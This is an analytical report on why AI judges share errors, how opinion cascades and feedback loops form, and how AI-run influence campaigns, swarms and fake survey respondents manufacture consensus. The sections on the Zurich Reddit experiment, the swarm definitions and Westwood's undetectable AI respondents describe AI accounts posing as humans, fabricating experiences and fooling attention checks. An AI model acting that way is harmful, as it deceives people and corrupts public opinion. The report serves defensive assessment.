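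Copies of a single model do worse. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small Llama model bet against each other on which of two answers was true. Ten copies counted as 1.4 independent forecasters and forty as 1.5, and no market did better than one copy working alone. They traced much of the overlap to preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people or other models rate highly. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, where shared mistakes may be unusually common.

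*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about real events, and cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for people. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because Spiro measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who know nothing and always guess near 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if they shared no bias.

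| Judges | Correlation ρ | Effective voices |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Ten agents at the correlation found between different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Nine models from seven families, judging sentences (Kohli) | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| The same nine models, choosing the better of two answers (Kohli) | 0.44 | 2.0 |

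Buying models from different companies is the obvious remedy, and the table suggests that it helps when the alternative is ten copies of one model. It helps less than the variety of brand names suggests. In Kohli's panel the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may bring little benefit. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

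p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

If two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the weaker checker repeats every mistake of the better one, 5% do. The formula depends on the checkers' error rates as well as on ρ, so a less accurate pair can let more false claims through even if its errors are less similar.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on five sets of true and false claims. They took the models' verdicts from written answers and from probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A defender choosing a second checker should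 therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to who made it.

Pairwise correlations also don't show how often every member of a panel is wrong at once, and when that happens no vote can recover the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems are few and a faulty answer key would look like a shared mistake. But Chen also proves that panels with identical accuracies and identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member fails.

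A defender can measure the actual panel's accuracy, the correlation between judges' errors, and the share of claims that every judge gets wrong. Each judge rates, alone, a set of claims whose truth the defender already knows, and the defender records which claims each judge got wrong. Kohli's estimates of effective voices stabilized after about 200 items. The set should include the kinds of claims an attacker would choose, because a panel that does well on arithmetic may do badly on water reports.

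Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for cases where nobody knows the right answers. The defender gives two judges a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both judges accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and the defender can count it without knowing any arithmetic. This count is only a minimum, because the defender can't distinguish judges who consistently choose the wrong side from judges who are right. Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs of claims, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds those 6 shared mistakes and misses the other 4.

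### Information cascades

People can make the same mistake even when their evidence is independent, if they see each other's verdicts before giving their own. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman describes a group whose members each privately draw three marbles from a bag, then announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but has heard three people say "red". The first speaker must have drawn at least two red marbles, so that draw and the fourth person's own are tied at 3–3 or favour red by 4–2 when combined. The fourth person therefore sensibly says "red". Everyone after that reasons the same way, and what they drew no longer affects what they say. This is called an information cascade, and it can happen even when everyone in the group is rational.

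A simpler version shows how much accuracy a group can lose when people announce their answers in turn. Suppose each person has one private clue that is right 60% of the time, and follows it unless the earlier announcements outweigh it. If the first two people agree, everyone after them gives the same answer regardless of their own clues. If the first two disagree, their announcements cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. The group ends up right with probability 0.6²/(0.6²+0.4²), or about 69%, no matter how many people take part. If the same 101 people voted in secret, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

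An attacker gains even more by speaking first. One unsuspected attacker who does so raises the chance that the group ends up wrong from 31% to 58%. Two attackers who speak first and agree make the wrong outcome certain, whereas in a secret ballot of the same group it would take about 20 attackers to raise the chance of a wrong outcome to even 50%. A note scheme that shows raters the running score, or lets AI writers read the notes already under a post, is vulnerable to this attack.

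In laboratory experiments, groups waste much of their members' information, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory predicts individual behavior less well. According to Zollman, some people follow their own evidence when the theory says they should ignore it, which helps everyone who speaks after them. Others treat late announcements as new evidence, although the people making them were only following the crowd. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues gave some participants evidence strong enough to justify breaking with the group, but those participants didn't always do so.

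### Averaging with someone who never changes position

Cascade models suit situations where people speak once, in order. On a forum, people influence each other repeatedly, and the usual model for that is one the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each member holds a belief between 0 (certain that the water is safe) and 1 (certain that it is dangerous). In every round, each member replaces their belief with a weighted average of their neighbors' beliefs and possibly their own. Under quite weak conditions, all the beliefs converge on one value.

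Averaging of this kind counts the same evidence many times, because an opinion that someone passes on comes back to them through their neighbours. It also gives more weight to people with many connections. Zollman notes that the group does best when its most reliable members are also the best connected. Two experiments found that group estimates leaned towards the first guesses of well-connected people, as the model predicts, but other experiments produced results that averaging can't explain.

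Now add one account that always reports 1 and never moves. Everyone gives it 2% of the weight and spreads the other 98% over the honest members' current beliefs. Nobody reserves any weight for the evidence they started with. If x is the honest members' average belief, then after each round

new x = 0.98x + 0.02.

The gap between the group and the attacker shrinks by 2% a round, so about half of it remains after 34 rounds (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5) and a tenth after 114. Eventually everyone agrees with the attacker completely. Halving the attacker's weight to 1% doubles the time this takes but doesn't change the outcome.

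The result is very different if members keep returning to their own evidence, as in a variant by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. Suppose each member gives 20% of the weight to their original evidence, 2% to the attacker and 78% to the group. If e is the average belief that the original evidence supports, then

new x = 0.20e + 0.02 + 0.78x.

Setting the new x equal to the old one gives x = (0.20e + 0.02)/0.22. The attacker's final share is 0.02/(0.02+0.20), or about 9%. A town that starts 10% convinced that its water is dangerous ends up about 18% convinced, instead of 100%. Members also keep disagreeing slightly because their evidence differs.

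In general, if an attacker has total weight w and members give weight s to their own evidence, the attacker's share of the final belief is w/(w+s). Ten stubborn accounts at 2% each would therefore get half if s is 20%. This makes s worth measuring. An engineer who rereads the laboratory certificate before each discussion has a high s, while someone who only asks what other people think has an s of zero and will eventually adopt the view of whoever never changes theirs.

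The calculations leave out the possibility that members become suspicious of an account whose opinion never changes. In one variation Zollman describes, members ignore opinions too far from their own. That would exclude an attacker who states an extreme opinion from the start, but it can also split the group into camps, and a more patient attacker could stay just close enough to members' opinions to keep influencing them.

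### Groups of models that drift on their own

A group of language models can settle firmly on an answer even when nobody is pushing it toward one. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole group. To study very large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents.

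Almost every group reached full agreement, often on a word its members had not initially preferred. Four models had nearly the same starting preference between "her" and "his", but groups of 24 agents built on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those built on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of 3 settled on "African" about 60% of the time, groups of 10 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

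The figures approach certainty as the group grows, much as they do in the jury theorem, but here there is no right answer, and the agents only amplify a small bias that arises from their interactions. A developer who tests ten agents could see mixed results and miss a bias that would determine the outcome every time among a thousand. All agents in a group ran on the same model and any two could meet, so a group of different models on a real network might behave differently. When Flint and colleagues let the agents exchange short messages, bias still grew with group size.

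*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) used claims that have right answers, such as whether a particular drug treats asthma. Each of its 2,560 runs connected 48 agents in a network for ten rounds. In every round, each agent received the number of its neighbours who agreed, disagreed or were unsure, along with their stated professions. The agents ran either on one general-purpose Llama model or on a mixture of that model and 14 versions of it with extra training in fields such as medicine and chemistry.

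Giving identical models different professions made them change their views more often, but had no statistically clear effect on how far the group moved towards agreement. Groups that mixed different models moved further. They began with about 70% of agents sharing the most common view, and that share rose by 17 to 19 percentage points over ten rounds. Part of this difference arose because most groups of identical models began in complete agreement and so could not move any closer. Savcisens and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, so the rise does not show that discussion made the agents more accurate.

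Calling one copy of a model "the doctor" and another "the chemist" does not produce two independent opinions. Using labels to prompt different ways of reasoning may work somewhat better. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies roles such as sceptic and domain expert, which lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44, but the ten still counted as only about two independent forecasters.

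### Feedback between people and AI

A small bias can grow when people learn from a system that has learned from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on those answers output "sad" 65% of the time.

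The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When a program can't determine which answer is right, it makes fewer errors by guessing the more common one. The same classifier reproduced a 3% tilt towards "sad" when it was trained on correct labels, but answered "sad" every time when it was trained on random labels with the same tilt.

New participants then judged the faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. At first they showed almost no bias, but by the last block they were answering "sad" 61% of the time before they saw the classifier's answer for each set. A control group that saw other people's answers instead developed no bias. Participants changed their answer in 33% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did. Much of that difference came from the label. People switched 32% of the time when Glickman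 and Sharot presented human answers as an AI's, and 17% of the time when they presented the AI's answers as a person's. These results suggest that people may give an AI several times the weight they give another person, although switching rates aren't the same as the weights in DeGroot's model.

The loop can also make people's own judgments more accurate, as it did in another task when participants worked with an accurate algorithm. They noticed its influence more readily than a biased algorithm's, although the biased one affected them just as much. These experiments tested quick judgments about faces, moving dots and photographs, and the main one used a small image classifier. Someone reading a water report has time to think and can look up the legal limit, so the figures may not apply to the note scheme.

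Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out mathematically when such a loop runs out of control. In their model, one AI system and N−1 people all estimate the same quantity and get fresh evidence in every round. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each person's belief, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI's summary of what everyone thinks. People treat the summary as independent, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. If

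(N−1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

confidence in the recycled opinions grows faster than the fresh evidence accumulates, and the group becomes certain of a false value. Below that threshold it finds the truth. With 100 people and one AI system, weights only slightly above 0.1 in each direction are enough. The threshold looks alarmingly low for a chatbot with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each opinion as the crowd grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

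Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents that repeatedly consulted an "authority" on debates taken from Reddit. The authority's views were only a summary of the agents' own. In one debate, about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents began in two opposed camps, but after 200 rounds almost all of them held the same view. Qiu and colleagues also studied records of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, though in other cases it grew over time. The drops are consistent with a feedback loop, but a new version can also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks.

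Spiro found no clear sign of the same influence among experienced human forecasters. The study followed 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what language models would have predicted, but they also moved towards what actually happened, and the models' influence was no longer clear once Spiro allowed for that. The forecasters were much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 such questions.

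## Assessing fake participants and manufactured consensus

Feedback between people and AI can mislead a group without anyone intending it. An adversary can mislead a group deliberately by adding fake participants who all agree, like the hundreds of accounts that make the town seem alarmed about its water. To assess such a campaign, investigators need to know how many people saw the accounts and whether anyone changed their mind or acted differently. They have good figures on how far many campaigns spread, but very few on whether the campaigns changed what people believed or did.

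### Why apparent agreement persuades

People are usually right to take agreement seriously. Suppose ten residents each judge independently whether the water is dangerous, and each is right 60% of the time. If all ten say it is dangerous, a reader who started with no opinion should be 98% sure that they are right, by the margin formula for independent advisers. One resident's judgment alone would justify only 60% confidence. If a single operator writes all ten posts, they count as one opinion at most, and they are no evidence at all if the operator would have written them whether or not the water was dangerous.

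A reader can allow for that possibility, but even a little suspicion can destroy most of the value of real agreement. If the reader thinks there is a 1% chance that one such operator controls all ten accounts, the warnings justify only 61% confidence that the water is dangerous. Even if it were dangerous, ten genuine residents with this level of accuracy would all give the same warning only 0.6% of the time, so a fake becomes a fairly likely explanation for perfect agreement. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) suggests that some manipulators may welcome exposure because it spreads this suspicion. People may also start accusing genuine users of being bots.

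Schroeder and colleagues argue that people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on the evidence. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s show how strong peer influence can be. Participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, which almost nobody gets wrong alone. When actors in the room all named the same wrong line, participants went along with them about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, most of the effect disappeared. Some participants said afterwards that they had never doubted what they saw but didn't want to stand out, so going along with a crowd doesn't prove that someone's belief has changed.

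Agreement looks even stronger when it seems to come from people who normally disagree. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI-run accounts to plant the same story in separate communities, adapting it to each, until it appears to have support across the political divide. A note scheme that relies on approval from both camps would be a natural target, because whoever runs the accounts can create members of both.

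### What separates an AI swarm from a botnet

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keeps persistent identities and memory,
2. coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content,
3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and human responses,
4. operates with minimal human oversight, and
5. can work across several platforms.

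Older botnets rely on repetition. Their operators schedule posts by hand, follow rigid scripts and inflate the number of posts and likes until the platform's ranking program shows the message to more people. Investigators can often find the accounts because their activity is too similar to be independent. A botnet attacking the water company might post the same sentence from 500 accounts in an hour. A swarm could give each account its own history and way of writing, keep it active in the town's forums for months, and stop making complaints that get no response.

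The combination of these capabilities matters more than any one of them. A patient person can keep up a false identity for years, and a simple program can post on five platforms. But it used to be expensive to keep thousands of different identities consistent while changing the campaign in response to its results. Schroeder and colleagues say that many of the resulting harms depend on how platforms rank content and whether people move to smaller communities or verified outlets.

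*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a largely different team, distinguishes several things that people often call swarms. A propagandist who uses a chatbot to write articles is doing AI-assisted content production. A person who directs a hundred AI-written personas runs a centrally managed network. The word "swarm" applies when the agents also divide tasks among themselves and adapt. Swarms that revise their own goals are still speculative. These distinctions help an assessor avoid mistaking a rise in AI-written propaganda for evidence of autonomous coordination.

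### A simulation with 80 coordinated agents

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether coordinated agents could shift the views of a whole population. They simulated 200 people by giving language models profiles based on real Reddit users. Each profile contained a starting position and a measure of how much the user's position had varied in the past. They then added 80 AI agents that always argued against the initial majority, and ran the discussion for 50 rounds on each of four topics. A classifier labelled each post as for, against or unclear.

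| Topic | Side the AI agents took | Final share on that side without them | Final share with them | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| Brexit | For | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |

The agents converted almost no one on feminism, but support fell by four points as some simulated people stopped taking a clear side. On Brexit, most of the gain came from people whose position had been unclear.

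He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which they call weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. Their results do not fit this explanation. Without the AI agents, 89.4% of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism and 79.5% in favour of feminism, so the larger majority gave way. Perhaps the Reddit users behind the capitalism profiles had changed position more often, which the simulation treats as a sign that someone is persuadable. Until someone tests this, the size of a majority is a poor guide to how well it resists manipulation.

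The number of agents also mattered. On abortion, 5 or 20 agents among 200 people had no detectable effect. The first sign of an effect came with 40 agents, or one in six of all participants, and the effect grew with 80 and 160. Elsewhere, He and colleagues put the lower limit at one agent for every 20 people, but in these runs even one for every ten had no detectable effect. The runs place the threshold only somewhere between 20 and 40 agents.

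A group whose members are mostly real should not be reassured by that threshold. In another run, He and colleagues put one AI agent among 50 simulated people and varied how many of them saw its posts. When nobody saw the posts, 10.4% ended up against abortion, compared with 23.4% when half did and 42.9% when everyone did. A single account promoted by a platform's ranking program thus had more effect than 80 ordinary ones. Posting less often weakened the effect, and 80 agents that posted only every eighth round made hardly any difference. The effect seems to depend on how much of what people read comes from the attacker, so an assessor should measure exposure as well as count accounts.

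Some of the shift in opinion lasted after the agents were withdrawn. When He and colleagues withdrew all 80 after 10 rounds, opposition to abortion soon fell back and finished only 1 point above its level without them. When the agents left after 20 rounds, the simulated people kept part of the shift. When they left after 30, opposition ended 5.5 points higher, which He and colleagues call statistically equivalent to leaving the agents in place throughout. But in the main experiment on the same topic, agents that stayed throughout raised opposition by 12.5 points, so either the results vary a lot between runs or much of the effect faded.

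The agents' tone also affected whose opinions changed. Compassionate arguments swayed more people overall, while moral condemnation swayed fewer but disproportionately affected those with strong prior commitments. An average across the whole group could hide that effect.

### How well models stand in for people

These results all depend on whether the simulated people respond to pressure as real ones do. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) checked this for 12 openly available models in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* They started from a study in which real people rated how far they agreed with statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then change their own. For each of 341 participants, they gave a model the person's demographic details and personality scores, showed it exactly what that person had seen, and asked it to respond.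 Each participant had three rounds, which gave 1,023 cases to compare.

For 10 of the 12 models, the spread of initial ratings differed significantly from the spread among people. The best model's ratings correlated at only 0.31 with those of the people it was supposed to imitate.

Most of the models also gave in to their peers more readily than people did. Proma and colleagues measured how strongly the gap between a participant's rating and their peers' ratings predicted the participant's change of rating. The correlation was about 0.32 among people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 for one small Llama model, and the difference was statistically clear for 8 of those 11. The other model, a small version of Qwen, barely responded to its peers. Two teams could therefore run the same simulation on different models and disagree about whether the group was vulnerable.

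Conformity among simulated people can make a simulation like He and colleagues' understate the power of coordinated agents as well as overstate it. Simulated people who follow the majority will ignore a small group of attackers more stubbornly than real people would, then give way more completely once there are enough attackers. They will also hold on to a new majority view after the attackers leave. The threshold and the lasting effect are therefore the results most likely to come from the models rather than from how people behave.

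Even the runs without attackers produced a result that seems unrealistic for Reddit: after 50 rounds, none of the 200 simulated users opposed feminism. He and colleagues checked that their profiles made the models' positions more realistic than a baseline without profiles, and they included a record of past positions, which Proma and colleagues' profiles did not. This is some reason to trust their simulated people more, but it doesn't show that those people react realistically to 80 coordinated strangers. He and colleagues also measured what the agents posted, and a real person may stop defending a view in public but still hold it.

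A simulation like this is still useful for choosing what to test. For example, it suggests that a forum should measure opinions again a few weeks after removing fake accounts. But the forum shouldn't conclude from the 40-agent threshold that it can tolerate 20 fake accounts.

### Campaigns that AI agents ran themselves

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in *The New York Times* in September 2026, is the clearest account so far of agents running real influence campaigns. Its sources are US officials and security researchers, who said that groups in Iran, China and Israel downloaded freely available Chinese models and used them to build agents. Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. Officials said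 this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

The fuller text, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes two campaigns. Investigators linked one to the Iranian state. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of 2026. Investigators traced the other campaign to IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv. Its accounts commented on Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

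IntelEye disputes this description. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* reports that IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek said the company was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents did little to increase engagement with the posts they commented on. Researchers might well run such a test, but if the accounts commented publicly on a real election, voters saw the same comments whatever the company intended.

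These campaigns match parts of the definition of a swarm. The accounts worked on several platforms, and the agents coordinated their messages with very little human supervision. The reports contain much less evidence that the agents remembered past conversations or changed tactics based on what worked, and the officials called the campaigns crude. This helps explain why Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote a month later that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to share the work for some time, with people supplying local knowledge, access and judgment, and AI supplying volume, translation and consistent personas.

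The public record is also incomplete because much of the detailed evidence comes from AI companies reporting on their own customers, and no company can monitor or shut down a model that runs on an attacker's hardware. The best-documented campaigns may therefore be the less autonomous ones. To learn about agents built on downloaded models, outsiders depend on what platforms and intelligence services choose to disclose. Meta reported in August 2026 that it had found Iranian and Israeli campaigns using AI, but gave no details.

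### How far documented campaigns spread

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, to grade the campaigns it finds. The scale measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it.

| Category | How far the campaign spread | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no sign of spreading further | "Tech and Tariffs", a set of accounts linked to China |
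| 2 | Several platforms but little pickup by real people, or one platform with some | "High Five", which flooded comment sections |
| 3 | Several platforms, with signs of reaching real audiences | IBI, an institute whose index praises Russia |
| 4 | Other media, such as news outlets | Articles by fake journalists working for an Iranian campaign |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician responds to it or spreads it | A Russian hoax involving schools in Peru |
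| 6 | A change of policy or a call to violence | None so far |

Influence operations often receive low ratings. In its report on "High Five", OpenAI found no comment with ten or more likes, replies or shares, and most comments had none. IBI appears near the bottom of its category, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, and few of the posts about it attracted many views. A Chinese campaign against American data centres tried to exploit real worries about energy prices, but OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity.

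The examples in categories 4 and 5 come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026), which describes two campaigns that had used ChatGPT. The operators of the Iranian campaign tried two methods, which allows an unusually direct comparison. They invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors. They also produced batches of social media comments. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of the articles. The comments drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in category 4 and the comments in category 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front"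 Influence Operations* (2026).

The Russian campaign reached category 5 with a fake email. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one of the events. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

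AI played only a small part in that success. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and OpenAI warns that they also took credit for events they had not caused. The operation worked without a manufactured crowd because the schools trusted what looked like an instruction from an authority, and newspapers and a politician then publicized it. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert campaigns in two and a half years, and it found that those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. For the note scheme, this suggests that one planted newspaper story about lead could do more damage than hundreds of fake residents, and real residents would then spread the story.

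### The covert experiment on Reddit

The Breakout Scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure this in people who did not know they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some made up personal experiences, such as being a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a model first estimated the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts and tailored the argument to them.

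Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view. The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* reported that AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025 after hearing of it from the researchers. After an outcry, the researchers decided not to publish the results formally.

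People on a real forum said they had changed their minds, without a researcher watching over them, which is better evidence of belief change than a count of views or followers. But the forum attracts people who are willing to reconsider, and awarding a delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of belief. The human comparison used ordinary comments on the forum. The researchers did not randomly assign posters to a person or a machine, so part of the gap could reflect which posts each replied to, and when.

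The accounts also tried to persuade individual posters with arguments rather than pretend to be a majority, so the result is more relevant to one-to-one persuasion than to manufactured consensus. The clearest lesson about fake participants is that the accounts ran for about four months in a busy, closely moderated forum before the researchers revealed them.

### AI respondents in opinion surveys

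Groups also learn what their members think from polls, so an attacker who falsifies a poll can mislead a group about its own opinions without persuading anyone. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent built to fill in online questionnaires. It gave answers consistent with an assigned identity and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to screen out careless or automated respondents.

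Westwood then calculated how many such respondents an attacker would have needed to reverse the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Between 10 and 52 would have been enough, at about five cents each. So few were needed because the race was close. Suppose 500 people answer a survey about the water, and 270 (54%) trust it while 230 distrust it. Adding 41 fake respondents who all say they distrust it would produce a majority against, even though they make up less than 8% of the sample. The same 41 would not reverse an 80–20 result, but could still make the minority look larger than it is.

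Westwood demonstrated what an attacker could do but did not measure how many respondents in published polls are AI. The danger is greatest for surveys that people join online for a small payment. An outsider has far fewer ways to enter a poll when the pollster draws names from a register and contacts each person at a known address.

A false poll is especially damaging because the press repeats it. Residents who trust the town's water read that most of their neighbours don't. People then believe, and assume their neighbours also believe, that the town is divided when it barely is. Politicians may respond to this apparent division, and later polls may find real distrust that the false one helped create.

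Journalists can make a similar mistake without a poll. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Journalists, officials and politicians are much more likely than average to be online. If they mistake what they read there for public opinion, a false consensus can spread through radio programmes and conversation to people who cannot see the accounts it came from. Corrections posted online may never reach those people.

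### The dispute over real-world effect

Sceptics can point to the best-known influence campaign, in which Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that employed people to run fake accounts, tried to influence the 2016 US presidential election on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues cite research which found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to its content, which shows that a campaign can produce a huge number of posts and still reach mainly a small group of people. The research also found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

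In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says questions remain about whether those campaigns influence public opinion. The best evidence on production supports the first point. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, while a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Propaganda that is easier to produce and just as credible could matter a great deal, or it could attract as few readers as the comments described in OpenAI's reports.

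Schroeder and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the 2016 Russian campaign. They note that its operators also wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, which a study of opinions and turnout may miss. They also think AI removes some of the campaign's limits, since people were expensive to employ and slow to adjust their messages. Their argument about what might happen is reasonable, but better tools do not guarantee a larger audience. OpenAI said both campaigns it described in October 2026 closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age.

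A finding of "no detectable effect" also depends on how small an effect the study could detect. Suppose half of the people in an unexposed group hold some opinion, and researchers want to know whether a campaign raised that share to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, they need about 1,600 people in each group. If the campaign raised it to only 51%, they need about 39,000 in each. The 2016 result is therefore good evidence against a large shift but much weaker evidence against a small one, which could still matter because some elections are decided by less than one percentage point.

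How much a defender should worry about fake participants depends largely on the size of the group. Shifting a nation's opinion means reaching millions of people who hear from many other sources, and the record suggests that fake accounts rarely do this. But a note on X may need only about ten ratings, and as few as 41 false responses could reverse the result of a survey of 500 people. An attacker can succeed in those systems without changing anyone's mind. The sceptics' evidence concerns public opinion, so it doesn't show that small groups with fixed rules for deciding are safe.

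### Grading reach, belief and action separately

An assessor should give a campaign three separate grades, because a high grade on one is little evidence of a high grade on the others. Some of the outlets that ran the Iranian campaign's articles had substantial audiences, but the category 4 rating does not show whether any readers changed their minds. The email in Peru went only to schools, yet at least one appears to have acted on it. Harassment can succeed without persuading anyone, for example if a councillor stops defending the water company after a week of abuse from fake residents.

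| Grade | What to measure | What people often mistake for it | In the water example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many real people saw the material, and how often | Numbers of accounts, posts or followers | Residents who saw the complaints |
| Belief change | The difference between people who saw it and similar people who did not | Likes, supportive replies or a change in tone | How likely residents think it is that lead exceeds the limit |
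| Action | Votes, ratings, purchases or decisions that would not otherwise have happened | The operators' own claims of success | Ratings against the note, or sales of bottled water |

To measure reach, the assessor should first remove other fake accounts from the audience. A count of nearly 80,000 followers may include bots, and a real follower may never see a post. The share of exposure that falls on the most exposed 1% is also worth recording, as in the study of Russia's 2016 campaign, where an average would have hidden how few people the campaign reached.

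An assessor needs a comparison group to tell whether a campaign changed people's beliefs. People who follow angry accounts about the water may have distrusted it already, so their opinions alone don't show that the accounts had any effect. The platform could compare residents whose feeds happened to include the posts with similar residents whose feeds did not. Surveying people before and after the campaign, if possible, would make the comparison much stronger. The assessor should also ask residents what they think their neighbours believe, since a campaign can distort that without changing anyone's own view.

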